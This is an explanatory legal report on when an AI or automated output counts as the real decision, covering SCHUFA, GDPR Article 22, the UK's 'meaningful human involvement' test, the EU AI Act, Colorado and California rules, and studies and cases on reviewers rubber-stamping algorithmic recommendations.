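SCHUFA's argument depended on the bank's refusal being the only decision. If it had been, a bank employee looking at the application might have been enough to take the case outside Article 22. But the court treated the score itself as a decision, and the employee had no part in producing it, so her involvement no longer mattered to the second condition.

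The court worried about circumvention. If the score were only a preparatory step, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. She couldn't get one from the bank either, because a bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The nursery official couldn't explain her refusal for much the same reason, but in that case the agency at least ran the system.

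After the judgment, SCHUFA could still produce credit scores, but it needed one of the exceptions to do so. The only possible basis for an exception before the court was a German statute on the use of scores. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that this statute was compatible with EU law, and the CJEU left that question to them.

### How strong is "strongly"?

The court held only that a credit agency takes an automated decision when it automatically produces, from personal data, a probability about a person's ability to meet future payments, and a third party "draws strongly" on that probability to establish, carry out or end a contract with that person.

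The court didn't say how strong the reliance must be. Elsewhere it wrote that the score played "a determining role", and it inferred the score's effect from the finding about refusals. These descriptions don't always fit the same case. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, an override rate of 5%. If its staff simply follow the score, the score has determined all 95 refusals. But if they read every application and would have refused 90 of those people anyway, the score has changed only five results. The CJEU didn't have to separate these possibilities, because the Wiesbaden court had already stated in its question that the third party drew strongly on the score.

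A low score nearly always led to refusal, but nobody found that a high score secured a loan. SCHUFA's score was therefore more like a veto, as Vital's recommendations were at the Hong Kong investment firm, and the court held that this was enough to make the score a decision.

It is less clear whether the ruling covers a system that an organisation runs for itself. The court described the danger of circumvention in a case with "three stakeholders", and an agency with its own system can't claim that somebody else holds the explanation. Boardman and Lölfing suggest in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that courts may be able to distinguish cases without this danger. But the court's broad definition of a decision doesn't require an outside supplier, and it would be odd if the nursery agency could escape the ruling by building its software instead of buying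 it. A court might not need to settle the point, since it could instead find that the official's review was token.

### One score, three banks

*To Score Is to Decide* (Nathan Genicot, Verfassungsblog, 2023) reports that OQ's score was 85.96%. Suppose she takes it to three banks. The first automatically refuses anyone below 90%. The second considers the score along with her income, her savings and three years of bank statements. The third receives the score but never looks at it. Under the SCHUFA test, the score is a decision at the first bank, probably not at the second and certainly not at the third.

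The legal status of SCHUFA's score thus depends on how the bank usually uses it. Genicot welcomes the judgment but thinks this will make it hard to apply. A credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a buyer will use the score. Banks, employers and insurers all use credit scores. One solution he considers is to treat every credit score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the buyer uses the scores.

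Boardman and Lölfing, who advise companies on data protection, think the judgment rests on a questionable premise. In their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider factors besides the score. They therefore expect the ruling to matter only where a supplier's output carries heavy weight, and think regulators overstate it when they apply it to AI systems generally. But the Wiesbaden court made a finding about what lenders did, and a contractual requirement doesn't show that lenders followed it. If a clause that nobody follows were enough to escape Article 22, suppliers could easily circumvent the law, as the CJEU feared.

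The objection about habits is correct, but it would apply to any test based on effective influence. An output's influence always depends on the person using it, and a rule that ignored this would have to count the third bank's unread score as a decision too. A more serious problem is that the SCHUFA test puts duties on a supplier who may not be able to see how its customers behave. The supplier could partly solve this by asking each customer how often it departs from the score, while a public agency that runs its own system can already find this out.

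### From jobseekers to Uber drivers

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to a public body within weeks. The Austrian employment service had developed software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work, and its counsellors were to make the final decisions about support. The court held that the estimate could still be an automated decision if it largely determined what the counsellors did, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine this. By contrast, an English court considering delegation would probably be satisfied that the counsellors made the final decisions.

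In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that once an output counts as a decision, the person affected is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

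Regulators also use software to choose whom to investigate. In its advice on Article 22, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), accepted that public bodies may, without a specific statute, use automated risk assessment to select people so that a person can then meaningfully assess each case. The body must first examine and address the risk of discrimination, and repeat that check periodically. This arrangement works well if selection only leads someone to open a file, but it would be harder to defend if selection also froze a family's benefits for three months, because the software would then have significantly affected the family before anyone looked at the case.

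The same authority has since imposed the most prominent penalty under Article 22, fining Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked some drivers whose ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers earned nothing through Uber. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions.

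This decision offers little guidance on how much human review is enough. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, the decision relied on a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority therefore did not have to ask whether anyone drew strongly on the software's output. Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed. According to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026), Uber considers the fine disproportionate and says that people are now involved in deactivations and drivers can challenge them.

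An earlier Uber case is more useful on that question. In April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the company's argument that it had a "human in the loop". Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court found on the facts that the reviews were only a symbolic act. European courts can therefore reach the same result in two ways, by finding that a reviewer contributed nothing, as in Amsterdam, or that the output was a decision before any reviewer saw it, as in SCHUFA.

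### Attempts to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data and technology. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make one. The Czech industry confederation SP ČR (2026) supports the change, arguing that legal ambiguity threatens compliance and innovation as companies increasingly use AI to make decisions.

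The circumstances would be much the same as today's three exceptions. In SCHUFA, the CJEU read the existing right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A provision that instead begins by permitting automated decisions might lead courts to read the exceptions more generously.

National governments resisted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise among the governments that appeared to drop the new structure. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, presented another text. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026) describes it as preserving the prohibition with limited exceptions, while making the exception for contracts easier to use. An automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it. A bank that could afford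 to have staff check every small loan might still be able to automate those decisions.

The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't start until the European Parliament settles its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Austrian privacy group noyb counts more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have proposed to the privacy parts of the package (*Ranking*). For now the existing Article 22 applies. The Commission's proposal and the April compromise were both about when a solely automated decision is allowed, so neither was designed to deal with the official who signs without reading.

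### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Regulators had to infer this test from the word "solely" in the old article, so the new wording makes it much harder to argue that a decision is not solely automated just because a person signed it.

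At the same time, Parliament made automated decisions easier to take by no longer requiring most of them to fit one of three exceptions. The main remaining restriction, in Article 22B, covers significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. An organisation can automate these only with the person's explicit consent, or if there are reasons of substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Under data protection law, the nursery agency could probably let software refuse licences by itself if it used no sensitive data. The agency would still need a statute that allowed this, given Lord Sales's doubts about delegating public powers to software.

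Article 22C provides safeguards in return. If an organisation takes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must

- give the person information about the decision,
- let her make representations about it,
- let her obtain human intervention, and
- let her contest it.

These safeguards don't apply once a person is meaningfully involved, because Article 22C covers only solely automated decisions. The reasoning is presumably that someone who has already had proper human consideration doesn't need a right to ask for it, which makes sense for the third safeguard but less sense for the first. If an official spends 40 minutes checking an AI recommendation against the file and then refuses the licence, Article 22C doesn't require anyone to tell the applicant that an AI system recommended the refusal. She can still appeal under the nursery statute and ask to see her personal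 data. The official still has a *Tameside* duty to inform herself, but the applicant may not know enough to complain of a breach.

The organisation using the AI is also the first to decide whether the AI is informing a decision or making it. An agency that wrongly thinks its officials are meaningfully involved won't send the notices that would alert people to the mistake. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect their rights. The committee called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator.

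So far, mostly guidance determines what counts as meaningful human involvement. Article 22A adds only that anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by *profiling*, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement is or isn't meaningful, so they could change the test without a new Act.

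The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, wrote its AI guidance when the old Article 22 applied. It expects much the same of reviewers as the 2018 European guidelines do, but also asks them to weigh up and interpret each recommendation and consider other relevant factors. According to the guidance, a supposedly human decision can become an automated one because of automation bias or because reviewers can't interpret the system's outputs.

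It also suggests monitoring what reviewers do. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. A reviewer who agreed with 990 of 1,000 recommendations could offer her notes on a few dozen files as evidence that she had examined them, but the nursery official would have no such notes.

British courts don't have to follow SCHUFA, because the CJEU decided it after Britain left the EU, though they may take it into account. The new wording in Article 22A could lead them to a different answer. It concerns human involvement in taking the decision, which suggests looking at what the bank's employee did. But a court must also consider the role of profiling, and if the employee refused nearly everyone with a low score, her involvement would be less likely to count as meaningful. OQ might then have rights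 in Britain against the bank, but not against the company that calculated her score and knew how it had done so.

### Preparatory work under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems before anyone uses them to decide a particular case. Annex III lists uses that the Act generally treats as high-risk, such as assessing whether people can repay loans or qualify for public benefits. Licensing nurseries doesn't appear to be on the list, so suppose instead that a benefits office buys an AI system to help handle disability claims.

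Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act's preamble explains that such a system has no effect on the substance of a decision. To qualify, the system must do one of four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
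- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a preparatory task, such as indexing, searching or translating a file.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever of these tasks it performs. The benefits office could therefore use an exempt system to translate a claimant's medical letters, but not to score her claim. A system that summarises the letters is harder to classify, because it is only doing preparatory work if it lists the documents and their dates, but has started to evaluate her if it describes her evidence of disability as weak.

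The supplier makes this classification before it sells the system, and must document it if it claims the exemption. Classifying by intended use avoids Genicot's problem, since nobody has to wait to see what a customer does with the output. But a system classified as preparatory can still influence the outcome if an overworked benefits officer reads only its index of the file before deciding. Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to her decision if her involvement was only token, regardless of the supplier's classification.

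Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

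These duties make good review possible, but a benefits officer could still neglect it, as the nursery official did. Article 86 helps claimants whether or not a person took the final decision. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system's output has the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027; the Council gave final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). For AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. A benefits office that starts scoring claims before December 2027 therefore doesn't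 yet have to use a system designed for oversight under Article 14, but the office can already break Article 22 if its officers only sign what the system proposes.

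## How do Colorado and California test whether a person really decided?

From 1 January 2027, California and Colorado will regulate decisions that people make with AI tools, which both states call *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT). California's regulations apply when a tool replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which is close to the British approach. Colorado's statute applies when a tool's output materially influences a decision, even if a person considered the case carefully.

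Neither state's rules would clearly help the nursery applicant. California's regulations bind businesses, not licensing agencies. Colorado's statute extends to "essential government services and public benefits", but a licence to run a nursery may not count as either. Both states' rules cover hiring and lending.

### California's three conditions

Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a tool substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who

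1. knows how to interpret and use the output,
2. reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information, and
3. has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The nursery official would fail the second condition because she read only the summary. A more conscientious person can still fail the first. Suppose a recruiter sees the number 83 beside a candidate's name and gives it some weight, but doesn't know whether it is a percentile, a forecast of performance or a measure of how closely the CV matches the advertisement. She isn't using the output competently, however long she spends on the file.

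If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the regulations don't apply. Otherwise, the business must tell people before it uses the tool. With some exceptions, it must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. On request, it must explain how the tool processed their information and what output the tool produced.

California's regulations apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law already covers, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million. Colorado's statute has no such threshold and also applies to non-profit organisations.

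### Influence in Colorado's statute

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved in May 2026, starts with a broad definition covering technology that processes personal data to produce output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The main limit is the phrase "materially influence", which sets two conditions. The output must be more than a *de minimis* (negligible) factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

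The statute excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses, as well as tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review.

Colorado's test is about the tool's output, whereas California's is about the person. A recruiter could meet all three of California's conditions and still change her mind because of an AI score. California would treat that as a human decision and not regulate it. Colorado could treat it as a human decision that a tool materially influenced, and the candidate would then be entitled to know about the tool. Britain's Article 22C gives no such right once a person is meaningfully involved.

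Colorado's threshold also looks lower than the European court's in SCHUFA, which required someone to draw "strongly" on a score. How much lower depends on what counts as *de minimis*, which the statute left to the attorney general to clarify.

### Two ways to measure a small factor

In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for when an output is *de minimis* and invited comments on which to adopt. Under Standard 1, an output would be *de minimis* only if it had a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact on the outcome". It wouldn't be enough that other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output would be *de minimis* if it wasn't a substantial factor, which might be the case if independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

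Suppose an employer gives 40% of the marks for a work sample, 40% for an interview and 20% for an AI score. Ana gets 72 for her work sample and 70 for her interview, and Ben gets 68 and 70. Ana is ahead on the human assessments, but the AI gives her 40 and Ben 80, so Ben wins by 71.2 to 64.8. Under Standard 1 the AI score clearly counts, because it changed who got the job. Under Standard 2 the employer could argue that the human assessments carried four times as much weight as the AI score.

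Under both standards, an output would be presumed to have had material influence if it was about the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding (or it screened the material she saw), and the decision was consistent with it. The standards differed in what a company could argue in response.

Under Standard 1, the company might show that the decision-maker recorded her own view before seeing the output, never looked at it, or decided contrary to it. It could also point to a documented rule that settled the matter, such as a minimum grade average. Under Standard 2, it would rely on evidence that she independently reviewed substantial other information, that the outcome was consistent with that information, and that she had the authority and understanding to decide. Ana's employer would have trouble showing consistency, because the other information favoured Ana.

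Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, concluded that companies would find it easier to escape the statute under Standard 2. Standard 1 also seems to measure effective influence better. If a manager writes "hire Ana" at 2 p.m., opens the AI scores at 2:15 and hires Ben, her note shows how the scores affected her decision. Evidence that she read the work samples shows only that she could have reached an independent view.

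The Department chose Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October, and the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted wording, which presumes material influence if a tool produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the company reviews it before or during the decision. Staney, who writes about recruitment, says the presumption begins as soon as the recruiter sees the score. Under the earlier drafts, the presumption applied only if the decision also matched the output.

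To rebut the presumption, a company can offer evidence that the person who decided

- carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information" other than the output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority to conduct her own review, and
- had enough expertise in the subject.

Neither of the August lists mentioned time. An official with four minutes per file might have the authority and expertise to disagree with a recommendation, but her employer could hardly show that she had enough time.

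A company can also offer evidence that it "made a decision that was not consistent with the ADMT output". This is strong evidence if it refers to the decision in dispute, because an employer that rejects the candidate the tool ranked highest has plainly not followed the tool. It is weaker evidence if it refers to earlier decisions, because the company is then in effect offering its override rate. A recruiter who has rejected the tool's recommendation in 30 of 200 cases can evidently disagree with it, but she may still have followed it blindly in the other 170.

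This list brings Colorado closer to California than the two statutory phrases suggest. In both states, a company will mostly want to show that a capable person with real authority looked at something besides the output. But Colorado makes the company prove it. The law firm Fisher Phillips, quoted by Staney, writes that "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

### The hiring manager

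In a hiring example in the adopted rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score while deciding. She can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review".

Now suppose she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else. According to Staney, she has no rebuttal, even if she had full authority to choose somebody else, because she did no independent review.

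California would probably reach similar results. The manager who interviews everyone is involved in the decision if she understands the scores, but the manager who takes the top name isn't. The second manager's candidates might still have no right to opt out or appeal, because California makes an exception for a tool used solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

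The conscientious manager's position differs more between the states. In California, the regulations don't apply to her if she meets the three conditions. In Colorado, she needs records. Staney says that in 20 years of recruitment he can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they decided on a candidate. Her interview notes and comments on the work samples would help, especially if she wrote them before she saw the scores. A tidy explanation written after a complaint would be less convincing, as with the trustee's minutes.

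The two tests also concern different kinds of competence. California requires the reviewer to understand the output, while Colorado's rebuttal evidence concerns her expertise in the subject. An experienced engineer who hires other engineers may be able to recognize good work without knowing what the score means. If she gives the score some weight, she fails California's first condition, but her employer might still rebut Colorado's presumption by showing how thoroughly she assessed the work.

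### One loan in two states

Suppose an applicant asks for a $15,000 loan. The lender's AI system estimates a 12% chance that she will default and recommends refusal. An underwriter, who understands the estimate and has authority to approve the loan, refuses it.

| What the underwriter did | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation without opening the file | The regulations apply | The statute applies, and the lender has no good rebuttal |
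| Read the payslips and bank statements, and refused because debt repayments already took 55% of income | The regulations don't apply | The presumption applies, but the lender can probably rebut it |
| Read the same papers, found the case close and let the estimate settle it | The regulations don't apply | The statute probably applies, because the estimate affected the outcome |

The last row shows the main difference between the tests. California treats the underwriter as involved because she made a real decision, but the applicant would have got the loan if the estimate had been lower. Colorado's statute is aimed at this kind of influence, but it may be hard to detect under the state's rules. The lender's records could look the same as in the second row, with an experienced underwriter spending half an hour on the papers. Only a record of what she thought before she saw the estimate would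 distinguish the two cases.

California's regulations will apply to fewer loans than the table implies, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers.

If Colorado's statute applies, the lender has 30 days to send the applicant a plain-language description of the refusal and the tool's role in it. She can ask for the name of the tool and the kinds and sources of data it used. Federal law already requires lenders to send a notice when they refuse credit, and they don't have to send a second one if that notice also contains what Colorado requires.

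The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, which the Department later revised, illustrates what such a description might contain. In one example, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated score counted equally with her interviewers' scores. Under the draft, a company that couldn't explain how its tool had influenced a decision would have been in breach. A lender that bought SCHUFA-style scores without knowing how the supplier calculated them would therefore have struggled to comply.

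### Does agreement show influence?

Business groups wanted a narrower law. In July, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's and asked for rules to tighten it. By October, the US Chamber of Commerce was content with Standard 2 but objected to the presumption. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". Crenshaw said the rule "penalizes accuracy" because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption.

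The point about correlation is right, since an underwriter who always agrees with a tool might have refused most of the same applicants without it. But the rest would have got their loans, and those applicants can't tell that they were affected. Only the lender has the file, so it makes sense to ask the lender for the evidence. A wrong presumption also has fairly minor consequences, since it leads to notices and perhaps a review, not a finding that the lender treated anyone unfairly.

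Crenshaw also argues that the presumption removes the incentive to have a person review cases. This seems mistaken, because a proper review is the main way to rebut the presumption. The incentive would disappear only if proving the review cost more than sending the notices. That could happen at a small firm that would otherwise have no reason to keep detailed notes, and such a firm might accept that the statute applies.

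The Chamber asked the Department to replace the requirement that the decision match the output with factors such as the reviewer's authority and independent work. If the adopted rule dropped that requirement and kept the presumption, as Staney's account suggests, it is broader than the rule the Chamber opposed. The presumption would then also apply to a recruiter who sees a score and decides against it, although she would have an obvious way to rebut it.

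The Chamber also asked to exclude tools that apply fixed rules set by people, because they exercise no discretion. This is reasonable for a bank that refuses anyone whose debt repayments exceed 45% of income, because the bank's managers chose the rule and the software only does arithmetic. It is less reasonable if the rule is "refuse anyone with an AI risk score above 70". People chose the cutoff, but the tool's scores determine who exceeds it, so exempting such rules would let a company avoid the statute by adding a cutoff to any score.

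By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC called for stronger rules in comments submitted with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing on 26 October. There is a good case for a stricter standard than the one the Department chose. As in Britain, the company is the first to judge whether the law applies, and an applicant it wrongly leaves out gets no notice. Letting the company treat a factor as minor because others were bigger makes this mistake more likely, as Ana's case shows.

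### Asking a person to look again

Neither state requires a person to make the original decision. A Colorado lender can let software refuse a loan by itself if it gives the proper notices, but the applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review". The lender must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute requires a reviewer who can approve, change or override the decision and who

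- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available,
- has training for the task,
- "does not default to the system output", and
- has enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The statute requires more than Crenshaw's summary of it, which mentions only training and authority. Crenshaw uses that summary to argue that the Department's rules on review are too prescriptive. But a rule requiring the reviewer to read the applicant's bank statements would only be applying the statute's own words about primary evidence.

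The August draft went further in some respects. It said the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. Managers could not steer the reviewer or retaliate if the reviewer overruled them. The lender would have to prove that a review wasn't commercially reasonable. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as housing.

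It also let the type of review depend on the complaint. In one example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer only has to check that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the card's threshold. In another, a landlord's tool counts rental violations that an investigation had already cleared. The reviewer has to look at the tenant's evidence, because running the tool again on the same data would repeat the mistake.

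The store card example is hard to reconcile with a right to human reconsideration. Checking that a machine followed its settings may find a fault, but it won't show whether the threshold made sense for this customer. Such a check may be tolerable for a store card, but it would be a poor review of the $15,000 loan if the applicant explained that her low score came from a bill her former husband had failed to pay.

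Under the adopted rules, the company must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review, presumably because a reviewer who relied on the same system, or a similar one, might repeat the first person's mistake. The reviewer can still look at the original output, which she needs to see to understand what went wrong.

It is less clear whether the reviewer could use a different tool to search 300 pages of bank statements. The August draft barred "ADMT" from assisting, but the statute's definition of ADMT excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information. If the adopted rule uses the same definition, the lender could argue that a summary is allowed. Even if it is, the reviewer wouldn't have considered all the relevant evidence if the summary left out the payment that explained the applicant's low score.

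### A law on hold

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's statute. It gives applicants no new right to sue, although they keep their existing rights under discrimination law. Until 2030, a company will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general acts, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

For the moment, the attorney general can't enforce the new statute. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law that the statute replaced, and that enforcement has been suspended. Staney reports that the court's order lasts until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's challenge. At the start of December, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final.

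The hold doesn't change the date in the statute, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The statute also requires companies to keep records of their compliance for at least three years. The Chamber had asked for at least twelve months to prepare. An employer that waits for the judge to rule before keeping records could find it hard to show later what its recruiters looked at in January.

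## What do people do with the AI recommendations they review?

The laws of Europe, Britain, California and Colorado all depend on what a reviewer does with an AI output, but lawyers mostly have to infer this from records and job descriptions. Researchers have tried to observe it directly, and have found that wrong recommendations mislead many reviewers, including experienced ones. The size of the effect varies a lot, and some recent trials with language models detected no effect or found that people made poor use of good advice.

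### Two tests of influence

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it can mislead because it leaves out the errors that officials miss. Suppose officials at each of two agencies override 2 in every 100 recommendations. At the first agency, the system is wrong in 2 of every 100 files, and the officials catch both errors. At the second, it is wrong in 10 and they catch 2, so the agency issues 8 wrong decisions in every 100.

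To measure influence, an agency needs to know what its officials would have done without the system. Say the nursery agency divides 200 files at random between two groups of officials. The system produces a recommendation for every file, but only the second group sees them. The first group's decisions match the recommendations in 85 of 100 files, and the second group's match in 98. Most of the second group's agreement would have happened anyway, but the recommendations changed at least 13 outcomes in 100.

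The true number of changed decisions could be a little higher, because some officials may react against the system and reject a result they would have reached by themselves. The figure of 13 is the number of files that the recommendations moved from disagreement to agreement, minus the number they moved the other way. At most 15 files in 100 could have moved to agreement, and at most two could have moved away from it, because only two ended in disagreement. If each decision is a simple yes or no, the total number of changes is therefore between 13 and 17. With 100 files in each group, the gap of 13 could easily be off by seven or eight points through chance.

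This test compares decisions made with a recommendation to decisions made without one. It doesn't show whether the officials would have rejected a wrong recommendation, which is the better guide to who decided. To find out, the agency can take 40 old files whose right answers it knows, show officials the opposite recommendation for each, and count how many errors they catch. If they catch ten, the system's output settled the other 30 cases, even though the officials had everything they needed to reject it.

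The result of a test depends on which errors the agency includes. Officials will catch a recommendation to license a nursery that has closed, but may miss one that misreads the date on a fire certificate. Frequent errors also make reviewers more alert, so a test in which a third of the recommendations are wrong may overstate how carefully they check a system that is wrong once a month.

Psychologists often ask the same person to answer twice, before and after seeing advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that come from such experiments. The *switch fraction* is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. The *weight of advice* applies to numbers, and is usually calculated as

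(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If an official puts the risk of a breach at 4%, sees an AI estimate of 12% and settles on 10%, she has given the advice a weight of 0.75, because she moved three-quarters of the way from her estimate to the AI's. The weight doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate, so researchers also distinguish *overreliance* (following bad advice) from *underreliance* (rejecting good advice).

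### Overrides in government offices

Officials reportedly rarely changed the outputs of two European systems. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Spanish police use VioGén to score the risk that someone who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. The Eticas Foundation's external audit (2022) found that officers kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases.

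Neither figure has a comparison group, so neither measures how much the recommendations influenced decisions. Even so, the Polish figure is hard to explain unless clerks deferred to the system a good deal. Sorting people by how far they are from finding work takes judgement, and two clerks working separately would surely disagree about more than one person in 170. The Spanish figure is more ambiguous, since officers might have reached most of the same ratings without seeing the scores.

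### Doctors who review insurance claims

Many American states expect a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest insurers, uses a system called PxDx that checks each test or procedure against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts it. In 2023, ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

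A doctor who used to work at Cigna told ProPublica that signing off a batch of 50 files took about ten seconds. Even without an override rate, that speed shows that the doctors weren't reading them. Appeals would reveal few of the errors, because only 5% of patients would appeal, by Cigna's estimate. In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test, and the patient, himself a doctor, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting a deficiency requires a test. An outside reviewer later overruled both Cigna doctors.

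Cigna told ProPublica that it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could use it to reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2025) also denied, in its answer to a lawsuit, that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx may well be simpler than most of the systems in this debate. If it only matches codes against a list, the people who wrote the list made most of the decision that the doctors signed.

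The lawsuit is still open, with a trial date of 30 November 2027. The patients who brought it say in the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) that Cigna's reviewers denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". A federal judge in California dismissed some of their legal claims but allowed others, including those for breach of fiduciary duty. He relied on Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

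In a similar case, patients allege that UnitedHealth used its nH Predict tool to refuse care, although the company's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The tool projects how many days a patient will need in a rehabilitation or nursing facility. Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that a company spokesperson has said the tool doesn't make coverage determinations.

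How managers treat their staff may affect how much influence an AI recommendation has. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers told clinical employees to keep stays within 1% of the projected days. For a 20-day stay, that is a margin of less than five hours. If the report is right, employees who followed their own judgement instead of the projection would have missed their target, and the projection would have strongly influenced decisions even if a doctor had signed every refusal.

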